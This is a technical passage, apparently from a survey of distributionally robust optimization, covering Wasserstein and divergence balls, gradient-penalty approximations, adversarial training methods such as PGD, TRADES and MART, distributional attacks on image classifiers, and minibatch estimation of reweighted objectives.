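| ∞ (pointwise) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.323 |

The paper's main finding is that the two methods behave alike, as do all the orders between them. It measures error as the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the noise-free values at the training inputs. With bounded inputs, Gaussian noise and a radius proportional to √(log d/N), where d is the number of inputs per example, this error falls at least as fast as 1/√N for every p. It falls as 1/N if few of the true weights are non-zero, the inputs aren't too strongly correlated and distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The radius doesn't depend on the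 noise level for any p. In simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the error fell at the predicted rates. These rates are upper bounds, so the choice of p could still matter on some data.

They do find a difference at extreme radii. With more weights than examples, the model can normally fit the training data exactly in many ways. For small enough r, robust training still fits the data exactly and chooses the solution with the smallest dual norm. This is because, near an exact fit, allowing some residual raises the robust loss by an amount proportional to r, while the smaller weights it permits lower it only by an amount proportional to r². The largest radius with an exact fit is the same for every p above 2, and at p = 2 it is at least as large and typically larger.

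When r is large enough, the best model has all weights zero. This happens once r reaches the norm of the average of xᵢyᵢ divided by an average size of the labels, which is the root mean square for p = 2 and the mean absolute value for pointwise perturbation. The root mean square is at least as large as the mean absolute value, so the square-root lasso (p = 2) reaches zero weights at the same radius or a smaller one. It therefore tends to have a narrower range of radii in which the model has some nonzero weights but does not fit the data exactly.

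### Smooth losses: a penalty on the gradient

For a general smooth loss there is no exact formula, but there is an approximation for small r. Over a short move, the loss is nearly linear. Moving example i a distance tᵢ in the worst direction raises its loss by about tᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The adversary maximises the average of tᵢgᵢ while keeping the average of tᵢᵖ at or below rᵖ. Hölder's inequality gives the answer:

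V = E_P̂[ℓ] + r·(E_P̂[‖∇ℓ‖*^q])^(1/q) + o(r), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here o(r) means an error that becomes negligible relative to r as r shrinks. The best moves are proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). For p = 2, the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms, and examples with larger gradients move further. For pointwise perturbation, q = 1, so the penalty is the average of the gradient norms and every example moves by r.

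Kuhn and colleagues adapt this result from Bartl, Drapeau, Obłój and Wiesel (2021) and Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2024). They assume that p > 1, that the loss's gradient doesn't change too fast, that certain powers of the gradient's norm have finite averages, and that over long moves the loss grows no faster than distance to the power p.

For p = 2, Shafiee and colleagues give an upper bound that holds at every radius. It replaces the unknown error with r²/2 times the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. In the regression example, the gradient norm is 2|eᵢ|‖θ‖*, with a root mean square of 4, so the gradient penalty is 0.4. The Lipschitz constant of the gradient is 2‖θ‖*² = 8, which adds 0.04. Adding both terms to the average loss of 1 gives 1.44, which equals the worst-case expected loss, so the bound is exact in this example.

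The logistic example shows why the requirement p > 1 matters. The slope at margin 3 is 0.095, so for r = 0.1 and p = 2 the expansion predicts an increase of 0.0095. The true increase is 0.0104, which the adversary achieves by moving the whole example by 0.1. At order 1 the increase is 0.2, about twenty times as large, because the adversary can move a small fraction of the mass far enough to reach the region where the loss is steepest. At order 2, such long moves use too much of the transport budget to be worthwhile.

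### Where the expansion fails

The expansion can be inaccurate when r is large. In the regression example with r = 1, it gives 1 + 4 = 5, but the true worst case is 9. If a loss levels off away from the data, the expansion overstates the worst case because it continues along the initial slope. If the gradient is zero at every training example, the penalty is zero however steep the loss is nearby. Attacks and training methods that rely on this expansion, which the next section covers, have the same weakness.

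The expansion can be inaccurate near a kink in the loss. Suppose the loss is the larger of 0 and z, as in a ReLU unit, and all the data are at z = −0.01. The gradient there is zero, so the expansion gives no increase in the loss. With r = 0.1 and p = 2, however, the adversary moves all the mass past the kink to 0.09 and raises the loss by 0.09. The expansion becomes accurate only when r is well below the distance to the kink, and a ReLU network can have many kinks near each example. If an example is exactly at a kink, the gradient isn't defined.

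The expansion can be wrong when data lie on the boundary of the input space. Suppose the loss is z, inputs z lie between 0 and 1, and all the data are at 1. The gradient is 1, so the expansion gives an increase of r, but the true increase is zero because the loss is already at its maximum. Kuhn and colleagues state the expansion for any convex input space, but one step of the proof requires that each example can move a short distance in the worst direction, which may be impossible on the boundary. This case is common because many images have pixels that are exactly black or white.

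A Lipschitz bound avoids the first two problems, because it is an upper bound at every r and needs no gradient. For a deep network, however, people usually compute one by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, and the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10 in Euclidean distance, so the product is 100. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With three such pairs in a row, the product is a million and the true constant is still 1.

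### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the single slope L with a curve. For each training example, let Δᵢ(t) be the largest increase in loss that the adversary can achieve within distance t. A Lipschitz bound is a straight line above all these curves. Chu instead takes the largest Δᵢ at each distance, treats it as a function of tᵖ, and finds the lowest concave curve on or above it. By Jensen's inequality, the height of that curve at rᵖ is an upper bound on the increase in expected loss.

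A matching lower bound is the average gain when the adversary moves a share (r/t)ᵖ of each example's mass a distance t, choosing the best t ≥ r for each example separately. Neither bound requires the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz.

For example, the square root of the absolute residual is infinitely steep at zero, so its Lipschitz bound is infinite. But moving a data point a distance t raises the loss by at most √(t‖θ‖*), which is already concave in t. With ‖θ‖* = 2 and r = 0.1, the expected loss therefore increases by at most √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

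The upper bound can be loose when the examples differ, because it treats every example as if it were the most vulnerable. For the two examples with residuals 0 and √2, the exact order-2 worst case is 1.44, while the lower bound is 1.32 and the upper bound is 1.61. The two bounds coincide if both residuals have size 1.

For a neural network the curves Δᵢ are usually intractable, so Chu instead uses an adversarial score, which is any non-decreasing concave function F(t) that bounds how far the output can change when the input moves by t. Scores can be combined layer by layer, since if h feeds into g, the pair has score F_g(F_h(t)). For a layer of tanh units, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the score is 2 tanh(t/2). At t = 4 this is 1.93, while the Lipschitz bound is 4. At t = 0.1 the two agree to three decimal places, so the score improves on the Lipschitz bound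 mainly for larger perturbations. Sigmoid, softmax and normalisation layers also have scores that level off as t grows.

The scores of linear layers, ReLU units and the cross-entropy loss are straight lines whose slope is the Lipschitz constant. For a plain ReLU classifier, the method therefore returns the product of the layer constants again, and the pair of layers above would still get a score of 100t. The score also bounds the order-1 worst case even when the ball has a different order. It is therefore infinite for squared error, even at order 2, where linear regression has an exact formula.

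Chu tested the score on 1,000 random points of the Madrid road network. Chu trained a small tanh network, with two layers of 16 units, to predict the shortest travel time to the city centre from a point's coordinates, with absolute error as the loss. For radii up to 0.001, the score was well below the Lipschitz bound, and it fluctuated less during training than the gradient penalty did. Using tanh units favours the score, because they are where it improves on a Lipschitz constant. The score and the gradient penalty also aren't fully comparable, because the transport cost allowed travel times to change too, while the gradient penalty as Chu defines it covers only the coordinates. Chu doesn't compare the three estimates with the true worst case, so the test doesn't show how loose the remaining bound is.

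## How is ordinary adversarial training related to a Wasserstein ball?

Pointwise adversarial training with radius r is DRO over a Wasserstein ball of infinite order. A ball of finite order with the same radius limits only an average of how far the examples move, so its adversary can also move some examples farther than r by moving others less. On image classifiers built to resist pointwise attacks, this has lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 18 percentage points.

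### Why the two problems are the same

The claim is that, for any loss and any finite sample,

sup of E_Q[ℓ(z)] over all Q within infinite-order distance r of P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ sup over ‖z − zᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(z)

For any Q in the ball on the left, some coupling turns P̂ into Q without moving any mass further than r. (*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a theorem that a best coupling always exists.) The mass that starts at zᵢ ends within r of zᵢ, so its average loss is at most the largest loss within r of zᵢ. Averaging over the examples shows that E_Q[ℓ(z)] is at most the right side.

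For the other direction, the adversary can move all the mass at each zᵢ to the worst point within distance r. The resulting distribution is in the ball, and its expected loss equals the right side. If there is no worst point, the adversary can use points whose losses are arbitrarily close to the supremum. If the distance between different labels is infinite, only the inputs can move, and the right side is the pointwise training objective.

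When the reference distribution isn't a finite sample, the rule that sends each point to its worst neighbour must also be measurable. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, such as the error indicator. For the error indicator, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) constructs a measurable map that moves every point within r of the error region into it. The worst-case error rate therefore equals the probability of the error region enlarged by r in every direction.

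Blanchet and Murthy's result for finite orders also enlarges the region, but by a distance that depends on the budget and on where the data lie. In the earlier example with P̂ uniform between 0 and 1, an order-1 ball of radius 0.02 raised the probability of z ≥ 1 to 0.2. A pointwise adversary with the same radius raises it only to 0.02, because only the points above 0.98 can reach 1.

Kuhn and colleagues write the infinite-order ball as a transport ball with a budget of zero. Moves of up to r have zero cost, and longer moves have a positive cost, so the budget rules them out. The radius is then part of the cost function. If longer moves have infinite cost, the robust surrogate loss is the largest loss within r of the example for every positive λ, so the ball and the penalised form are the same problem, as they were for a cap on the density ratio.

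The equivalence is useful in theory because the adversary then chooses a distribution, which allows minimax theorems to be applied. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses these theorems to study whether a model that minimises a smooth stand-in for the error rate under attack also minimises that error rate. The answer is linked to whether some worst-case distribution gives zero probability to the inputs at which both classes are equally likely.

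### What a limit on the average allows

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that an adversary limited to a finite-order Wasserstein ball is at least as strong as a pointwise adversary with the same radius. At the time, research on adversarial training and research on distributionally robust learning were still largely separate.

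In the earlier example, the data are 0 and √2 and the loss is z². With r = 0.1, the order-2 adversary moved only the second point and raised the expected loss from 1 to 1.21. A pointwise adversary moves the points to 0.1 and 1.514, where the losses are 0.01 and 2.293, so the expected loss rises only to 1.151.

A pointwise radius of about 0.136 would also give 1.21, but no fixed factor converts one kind of radius into the other, because the conversion depends on the data. If the points were −1 and 1, the mean loss would still be 1, but both adversaries would raise it to 1.21 at r = 0.1.

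With many examples, the order-2 adversary can concentrate its budget much further, moving each example in a share m of the data by r/√m. Tests on small colour images often use r = 8/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest change to any pixel. At that radius, an order-2 adversary can change 1% of the images by up to 80/255 per pixel, almost a third of the full range.

### Which threat each limit describes

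A per-input limit suits an attacker who has to avoid notice. Someone who alters one image to get it past a filter isn't helped by other people's images being unaltered, and a change of 80/255 would usually be visible. The pointwise radius is the most the attacker may change any image.

A limit on the average change suits a shift in the population of inputs as a whole. Suppose a hospital replaces some of its scanners, and only a minority of its images look quite different as a result. No small per-image limit covers this, but the average change may be modest. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) accordingly calls an adversary with a Wasserstein ball a "distribution shift" adversary. Such an adversary is a pessimistic model of the shift, since the new scanners don't affect mainly the images on which a particular classifier is weakest. Large changes can also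 alter what an image shows, yet its label stays the same under the usual cost function.

The average limit also has a statistical use. Suppose the true distribution P is within r₁ of the sample in Wasserstein distance of order p. If an attacker then perturbs each new input by at most r₂, the attacked distribution is within r₁ + r₂ of the sample, by the triangle inequality. Staib and Jegelka point out that robust training with radius r₁ + r₂ therefore bounds the loss on new data under pointwise attack. The argument also holds for infinite order, but r₁ is then often very large, because it must be at least the distance from even very unlikely inputs to the nearest training example.

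A bound on a model's order-2 worst case also bounds its pointwise worst case at the same radius. The reverse is false, and models can rank in opposite orders under the two worst cases. In the next table, r = 0.1, every example starts on the correct side of the decision boundary, and an example that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

| Model | Distance of examples from the boundary | Pointwise error rate | Order-2 error rate |
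| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | all at 0.11 | 0 | 0.83 |
| B | 20% at 0.05, 80% at 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Model A makes no errors against the pointwise adversary because every example is just out of reach. But the order-2 adversary can use a total of 0.01 in squared distance, and reaching the boundary takes only 0.0121 per unit of mass, so it moves 83% of the examples there. Against B, it uses 0.0005 on the vulnerable fifth, and the rest moves less than one further percentage point of the examples. Pushing examples further than r from the boundary doesn't reduce the pointwise error rate, so training that minimises that rate could well produce a model like A. The usual training losses do reward larger margins, though less and less as the margin grows.

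### Training with a shared budget

Staib and Jegelka also tried to train networks against the finite-order adversary. They fixed the radius instead of λ, partly because a penalty works badly when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel. Only the pixel with the largest change affects the penalty, so a few gradient steps on the penalty shrink the changes at only a few pixels.

The algorithm stores a budget for each training example, initially 0.1. At each step, it pools the budgets of a small batch, lets the adversary redistribute them within the batch, and records how much each example received. It then updates the model on the perturbed batch. If each example can move to only one destination, the highest loss the adversary can reach is at most LD/N below the true worst case, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and D is the longest move.

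Staib and Jegelka tested the method on the MNIST handwritten digits. As the order p rose from 2 to 7, the individual budgets clustered more tightly around 0.1 and the model behaved more like a pointwise-trained one, as the theory predicts. They evaluated the models against an iterative pointwise attack, and training on that same attack was the best defence. Order-2 training with several steps per batch did about as well as one-step pointwise training. They suggested that their algorithm might not have found the optimum, or that order-2 training might have traded higher pointwise loss for robustness to the stronger adversary, but a pointwise test can't distinguish these explanations.

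### PGD training, TRADES and MART as one problem

By 2022, pointwise training had several standard versions:

- PGD training uses projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves it. The model trains on the resulting inputs.
- TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the original and the perturbed input.
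- MART gives that divergence more weight when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label, and its ordinary loss also penalises confidence in the likeliest wrong label.

TRADES and MART don't fit the usual Wasserstein problem, because their losses depend on both the original input and the perturbed one. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) solves this by giving each example two copies of its input. The adversary may move one copy, but moving the other or changing the label has infinite transport cost. The loss can then compare the perturbed copy with the original.

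They then change the cost of moving the first copy so that it equals the distance up to r and is infinite beyond r. With this cost and a budget of r, the Wasserstein problem is exactly the pointwise one, because no move with finite cost is longer than r. The average cost therefore can't exceed r, so the limit on it never binds and the best λ is zero.

In training, Bui and colleagues replace the infinite cost with a finite one. Each unit of distance beyond r adds 1/τ to the cost, where τ is a small positive number. They also learn λ during training, raising it when the average cost is above the budget and lowering it when the average is below. The attack no longer projects back into a hard ball.

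The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four pointwise attacks, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) with r = 8/255. The columns marked "soft" use the new cost and a learned λ. Bui and colleagues ran the first pair of tests on 1,000 images. They ran the second pair on all 10,000 test images, using a large network, WideResNet-34-10.

| Training method | First network, standard | First network, soft | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, soft |
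| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 42.5% | 44.8% | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 53.82% | 54.45% |
| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | – | – |

The soft version was better each time, but mostly by less than one point, and a gain of 0.8 points on 1,000 images is eight images. The differences were much larger on MNIST when the test attack exceeded the training radius of 0.3. Under a PGD attack of size 0.4, accuracy was 0.6% for TRADES and 94.5% for its soft version. A gradient attack can fail even when a model isn't robust, so a gap that large would need to be confirmed with other kinds of attack at the same size. On CIFAR-10, doubling the attack size to 16/255 reduced accuracy to 9.5% for PGD training and 13.0% for its soft version.

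Sharing a budget across images may not have produced these gains. By the end of training, 78% of the pixel changes were slightly larger than r, and none was more than 10% larger. So the adversary had loosened its per-pixel limit a little for most pixels, rather than concentrating on a few vulnerable images. A slightly larger radius doesn't explain the gains either. Over attacks from 8/255 to 20/255, ordinary PGD training gained 0.75 points on average when its radius rose from 0.031 to 0.034, and nothing at 0.037, while the soft version gained 3.08. Bui and colleagues think the flexible boundary helps the attack find worse inputs. All their tests used per-image limits, so they measured only pointwise robustness.

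### Attacks that spread a budget across images

Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, noted that even researchers motivated by Wasserstein balls had tested their networks with pointwise attacks. They built an attack for the order-2 ball from the gradient expansion in the previous section. If gᵢ is the gradient norm at image i and g is the root mean square of these norms over all the images, image i moves by rgᵢ/g. When distance is measured by the largest pixel change, every pixel in image i changes by that amount, in the direction that raises the loss. The full attack takes many such steps and projects the whole set of images back into the ball after each one. At infinite order, the method becomes the usual pointwise attack.

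The attack also needs a suitable loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, keeps rising after the network makes an error, so an attacker who maximises it wastes budget on images that are already misclassified. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which many pointwise attacks use, has the same problem. For a correctly classified image, it depends on the correct class's lead over the runner-up, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Bai and colleagues rectified the loss by setting it to zero for every misclassified image. The gradient is then zero for those images, so the budget goes to images that the attack can still turn into errors.

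They tested the attack on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to pointwise attacks. The table gives average accuracies.

| Distance and radius | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, DLR | Order 2, rectified DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

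The true worst-case accuracy in the order-2 ball can't exceed the pointwise figure of 57.66%, so the higher results in the first row come from weak attacks. Testing with cross-entropy alone could have made the networks look robust to the distributional threat. The 45.46% result is still an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. Bai and colleagues found consistent results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes.

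They also used the expansion to estimate how much accuracy an adversary can remove, without running a long attack. The expansion gives the largest possible rise in average loss, which can be converted into lost accuracy. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 on images that the network gets right and 2.3 on those it gets wrong. If the attack barely changes these two averages, each percentage point of lost accuracy raises the overall average loss by 0.02, so an adversary who can raise it by at most 0.2 can remove about 10 points. For a batch of 100 images, the estimate took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the network, compared with roughly 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. The estimate is reliable only for small radii. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was above the measured accuracy for some networks.

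### Fine-tuning against the distributional attack

The follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), turns the attack into a training method. It keeps the TRADES objective but replaces the pointwise adversary with the order-2 one. The attack uses the rectified loss, but the model update uses cross-entropy because the rectified loss is flat on the errors the model needs to correct.

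A shared budget is hard to apply in batch training because the best change to one image depends on the gradients at all the others. Bai and colleagues estimate the overall gradient size g from a random tenth of the training set at every step. They set each batch's radius in proportion to its gradient size relative to g, then run the attack within the batch. This shortcut weakens the adversary. On the original TRADES network, the batch attack lowered accuracy by 6.6 points more than the pointwise attack did, while the full order-2 attack lowered it by 13.1 points more.

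They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for at most 20 epochs (passes through the data), using only original CIFAR-10 images. The first two networks in the table, the original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee (2024), had been trained on no other data. The network by Gowal and colleagues (2020) had been trained on extra photographs, and those by Cui and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2023) on 20 million synthetic images. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with r = 8/255 for both attacks.

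| Network | No attack | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

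Cui's network starts with pointwise accuracy 13.9 points higher than the TRADES network's and order-2 accuracy 10.2 points higher. Better pointwise training therefore also helped against the distributional attack, but the gap between the two accuracies widened from 14.1 to 17.8 points.

Fine-tuning improved order-2 accuracy for all five networks but reduced their accuracy on unaltered images. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks trained without extra data and fell for the other three. Bai and colleagues attribute the falls to fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone after training on much larger data sets. As with models A and B, some networks ranked differently under the two attacks. After fine-tuning, Chen and Lee's network was slightly more accurate than the original Cui and Wang networks against the order-2 attack, but more than 8 points less accurate against the pointwise attack.

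These gains depend on the settings, and the table shows the best of several configurations. With a higher learning rate and all layers trainable, the order-2 accuracy of Cui's network fell to about 19%. The main experiments don't include a comparison with 20 further epochs of ordinary TRADES, so some of the improvement in the first two networks may come from extra training rather than the new adversary. The order-2 test also used the same type of attack as the training, which favours the fine-tuned networks.

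The pointwise figures are probably too high as well, because they come from a 20-step gradient attack. The original TRADES network kept 57.05% accuracy under that attack, but Bui and colleagues list 53.08% for it under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues propose protecting pointwise robustness by training from scratch with both adversaries in one objective, each with its own weight. They did not test this because of the computation required.

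## What does reweighting by a divergence ball do for a trained model?

Training with a divergence ball gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses. In experiments this has lowered the loss on rare kinds of data and the success rate of attacks on some language models. It has reduced ordinary classification error much less, and it makes training more sensitive to mislabelled examples.

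### Training on minibatches

Large models are trained on minibatches, which are small random samples of the training data. For the average loss, the minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the full data set. This fails for a divergence ball, because each example's weight depends on the losses of all the others, and a minibatch contains only a few of them.

Training on the dual sometimes avoids the problem, because for given λ and η the dual objective is an ordinary average over examples. This works for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and the χ² penalty. For the χ² ball, where λ can approach zero, Namkoong and Duchi reported that the method failed to converge in practice.

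The simplest alternative is to treat each minibatch as the full data set and compute the worst-case weights within it. With the earlier losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4 and CVaR at α = 0.5, the fourth example gets weight 0.5 on the full data, and the worst-case loss is 2. In a random minibatch of two (drawn with replacement), all the weight goes to the larger loss. The fourth example is in the minibatch with probability 7/16, so its average weight is 0.44 and the average worst-case loss is 1.75. This average rises to 1.89 with minibatches of four and 1.97 with minibatches of eight.

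The minibatch value is never too high on average. In the dual, each minibatch gets the multipliers that suit its own losses best, whereas the full data set has to make do with one choice for all examples. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* bounds the resulting bias. If losses lie between 0 and B and a minibatch has n examples, the bias is at most, up to a constant factor,

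- B/√(αn) for CVaR
- B√((1 + ρ)(log n)/n) for the χ² ball
- B²/(λn) for the χ² penalty

A minibatch contains, on average, αn examples from the worst share α of the data. With α = 0.01 and n = 100, that is one example, so the estimate is poor. These bounds can't be improved much in general, because losses that take only two values, as in the example above, come close to them. If the losses are spread out without gaps, the bias falls as 1/n for every divergence.

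A designer can make n large enough that the bias is tolerable for the accuracy required, or remove nearly all of the bias with a multilevel estimator. This estimator draws a batch of random size, from 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240, where each doubling is half as likely as the last. It computes the worst-case gradient on the whole batch, subtracts the average of the worst-case gradients on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that size. It then adds this correction to the worst-case gradient on the first 10 examples. On average, the correction equals the difference between the gradients from a batch of 10,240 and a batch of 10, so the estimator has the bias of the larger batch but uses an average of only 110 examples per step.

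The table gives the number of gradients needed to come within ε of the lowest worst-case loss when the loss is convex, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary training needs about 1/ε², and computing the weights on all N examples at every step needs N/ε².

| Objective | Tolerating the bias | Removing the bias | Fewest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR | 1/(αε⁴) | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
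| χ² penalty | 1/(λε³) | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
| χ² ball | (1 + ρ)/ε⁴ | ρ/ε³ | at least ρ/ε² |

None of these counts depends on N. The χ² ball is the hardest case because the multilevel gradients can vary without limit. The paper therefore applies the estimator to the penalised form and minimises over θ and λ together, searching successive ranges of λ that each span a factor of two. Whether ρ/ε³ can be improved is open.

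Tolerating the bias worked better in the paper's experiments, which trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, for digit recognition and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Minibatches larger than 10 left little bias, except for the χ² ball on the digits. To get within 2% of the optimum, minibatches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 16 times less work than computing the weights on the full data for the digits, and 27 to 36 times less for ImageNet. With the χ² penalty on ImageNet, training took 16.5 minutes with minibatches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full data. The multilevel gradients were so noisy that training did not get within 2% before the runs ended. The minibatch objective values were biased about as much as the theory predicts, but the models that minimise the biased and exact objectives were more alike than expected.

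The bounds on the bias also hold for neural networks, but the counts in the table don't, because they require a convex loss. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, prove rates for a broad class of non-convex problems that includes some forms of DRO. These rates are for reaching an approximate stationary point, which may not be a good model. For smooth problems with N examples, the count grows with √N.

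### Does the worst case change which classifier is best?

The usual measure of a classifier is its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over a divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate, except that classifiers whose worst-case error is 100% are tied.

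Suppose a classifier has error rate e. Its errors all have the same loss, and so do its correct predictions, so the adversary can average its density ratios within each group without changing the expected loss. Because φ is convex, this averaging never increases the divergence. The worst-case error rate therefore depends on the classifier only through e. Reaching a given worst-case error rate m takes less divergence when e is closer to m, so a classifier with a larger e has a larger worst case, until the worst case reaches 1.

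With a χ² budget of 0.25, for example, an error rate of 10% becomes 25% in the worst case, 20% becomes 40%, and any rate of 80% or more becomes 100%. An engineer who chooses a model's settings by their worst-case error rate over the ball will choose the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate. A Wasserstein ball doesn't have this property, because its worst case also depends on how close the correctly classified examples are to the decision boundary.

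The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so training uses a surrogate such as cross-entropy. Minimising the worst case of a surrogate over a divergence ball can give a different model from ordinary training. Hu and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't fix the method. At a stationary point of the robust problem, each example's weight is a non-decreasing function of its loss. For models with a single real-valued output, including deep networks, the same point is therefore stationary for ordinary training with a steeper surrogate, whose slope is the original slope times that weight. For logistic loss and a KL penalty with λ = 1, the steeper surrogate is 1 + exp(−margin), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Both surrogates stand in for the error rate on the same training distribution. Hu and colleagues also prove that if the model can represent any function and the distribution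 is known exactly, some robust solution predicts the most probable label at every input, as ordinary training does.

A real model can't represent every function, so it has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and a steeper surrogate loss can change that trade-off. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that, on ImageNet, divergence balls raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by roughly 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. The theorem about 0-1 loss also doesn't apply when the goal is accurate probabilities or regression, because the training loss is then also the measure of success. In the same ImageNet experiments, most of the gains were in cross-entropy rather than in accuracy.

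### Reweighting groups instead of examples

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting the adversary weight each example separately. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 10%. One makes all its errors on a minority that supplies 10% of the data, and the other has the same error rate in the minority and the majority. A χ² ball of suitable radius gives both a worst-case error rate of 25%. If the adversary can change only the proportions of the two groups, the worst case at that radius is still 25% for the first classifier but stays at 10% for the second.

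To fix this, they let the user sort the training examples into groups, for instance by class or by the time and place of collection, and apply the divergence ball to the group proportions. They tested this with linear classifiers and a KL budget of 0.5. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary test error, then the worst-case test error when the class proportions can change.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Ball over examples | Ball over classes |
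| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0%, 14.4% | 11.5%, 15.9% | 12.7%, 13.8% |
| Satellite images | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

The group version had a lower worst-case group error than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which defined groups by class or by subcategory. The exception was the satellite images. Its ordinary error was usually higher. The test also favours the group version, because training and evaluation used the same groups and the same budget. The method does not protect against later shifts in the data that cut across the groups.

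### Outliers get the most weight

A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss under any good model, so the adversary increases its weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and each have a loss of 5, while the rest each have a loss of 0.1. Under a KL penalty with λ = 1, each mislabelled example gets 134 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. The ten examples together get 58% of the total weight, compared with 1% in ordinary training.

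The experiments by Hu and colleagues are consistent with this. In all twelve comparisons, training with a ball over individual examples gave a higher ordinary test error than ordinary training, by between 0.1 and 10.5 points. Ranking classifiers by ordinary or worst-case error rate gives the same order, so training with the ball can't have given a lower worst-case error rate either, although it did give the lowest worst-case surrogate loss. Hu and colleagues suggest outliers as the cause but did not test this by adding or removing mislabelled examples.

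Reweighting based only on losses can fail to distinguish a rare but genuine kind of data from outliers. In the digits experiment of *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the training data contained 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones, about 1% of the total. Reweighting reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with tuned ordinary training. No formula that uses only the losses can guarantee that gain for typed digits while also ignoring a similar number of wrong labels.

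Several measures limit the damage. A cap on the density ratio bounds it directly. With CVaR at α = 0.5, no example's weight can more than double, so the ten mislabelled examples could get at most 2% of the total. A cap also works alongside a KL penalty. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* combines the two, but to make CVaR smooth rather than to limit the effect of outliers. Reweighting whole groups also reduces that effect, because a few wrong labels hardly change the average loss of a large group. Hu and colleagues advise making sure that a regression data set has no outliers before applying a divergence ball to it.

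### When the model fits every example

Large neural networks can often fit all their training examples almost exactly. If the largest training loss is 0.001, the average loss and the worst-case loss over any divergence ball both lie between 0 and 0.001. A model with zero loss on every example minimises all of these objectives. Such a model may still do badly on new data from a small subgroup, and the reweighted training loss does not show this.

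Because λ has units of loss, a fixed penalty also reweights less as the losses shrink, whereas a fixed ball doesn't. If the losses 0, 0, 0 and 4 are divided by a thousand, a χ² ball with ρ = 0.12 still gives the fourth example a weight of 0.4. A fixed penalty of λ = 2.5 gave the same weight before the division, but now gives 0.25015, barely above the uniform weight of 0.25. A fixed ball therefore keeps reweighting until the end of training, although the objective is close to zero by then.

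One response is to keep the model from fitting every training example, by penalising its weights or ending training early. This leaves losses for the adversary to reweight, but makes the fit somewhat worse. The experiments above don't show how well this works for large networks, because Hu and colleagues trained only linear models, and *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses only linear classifiers with a squared-norm penalty.

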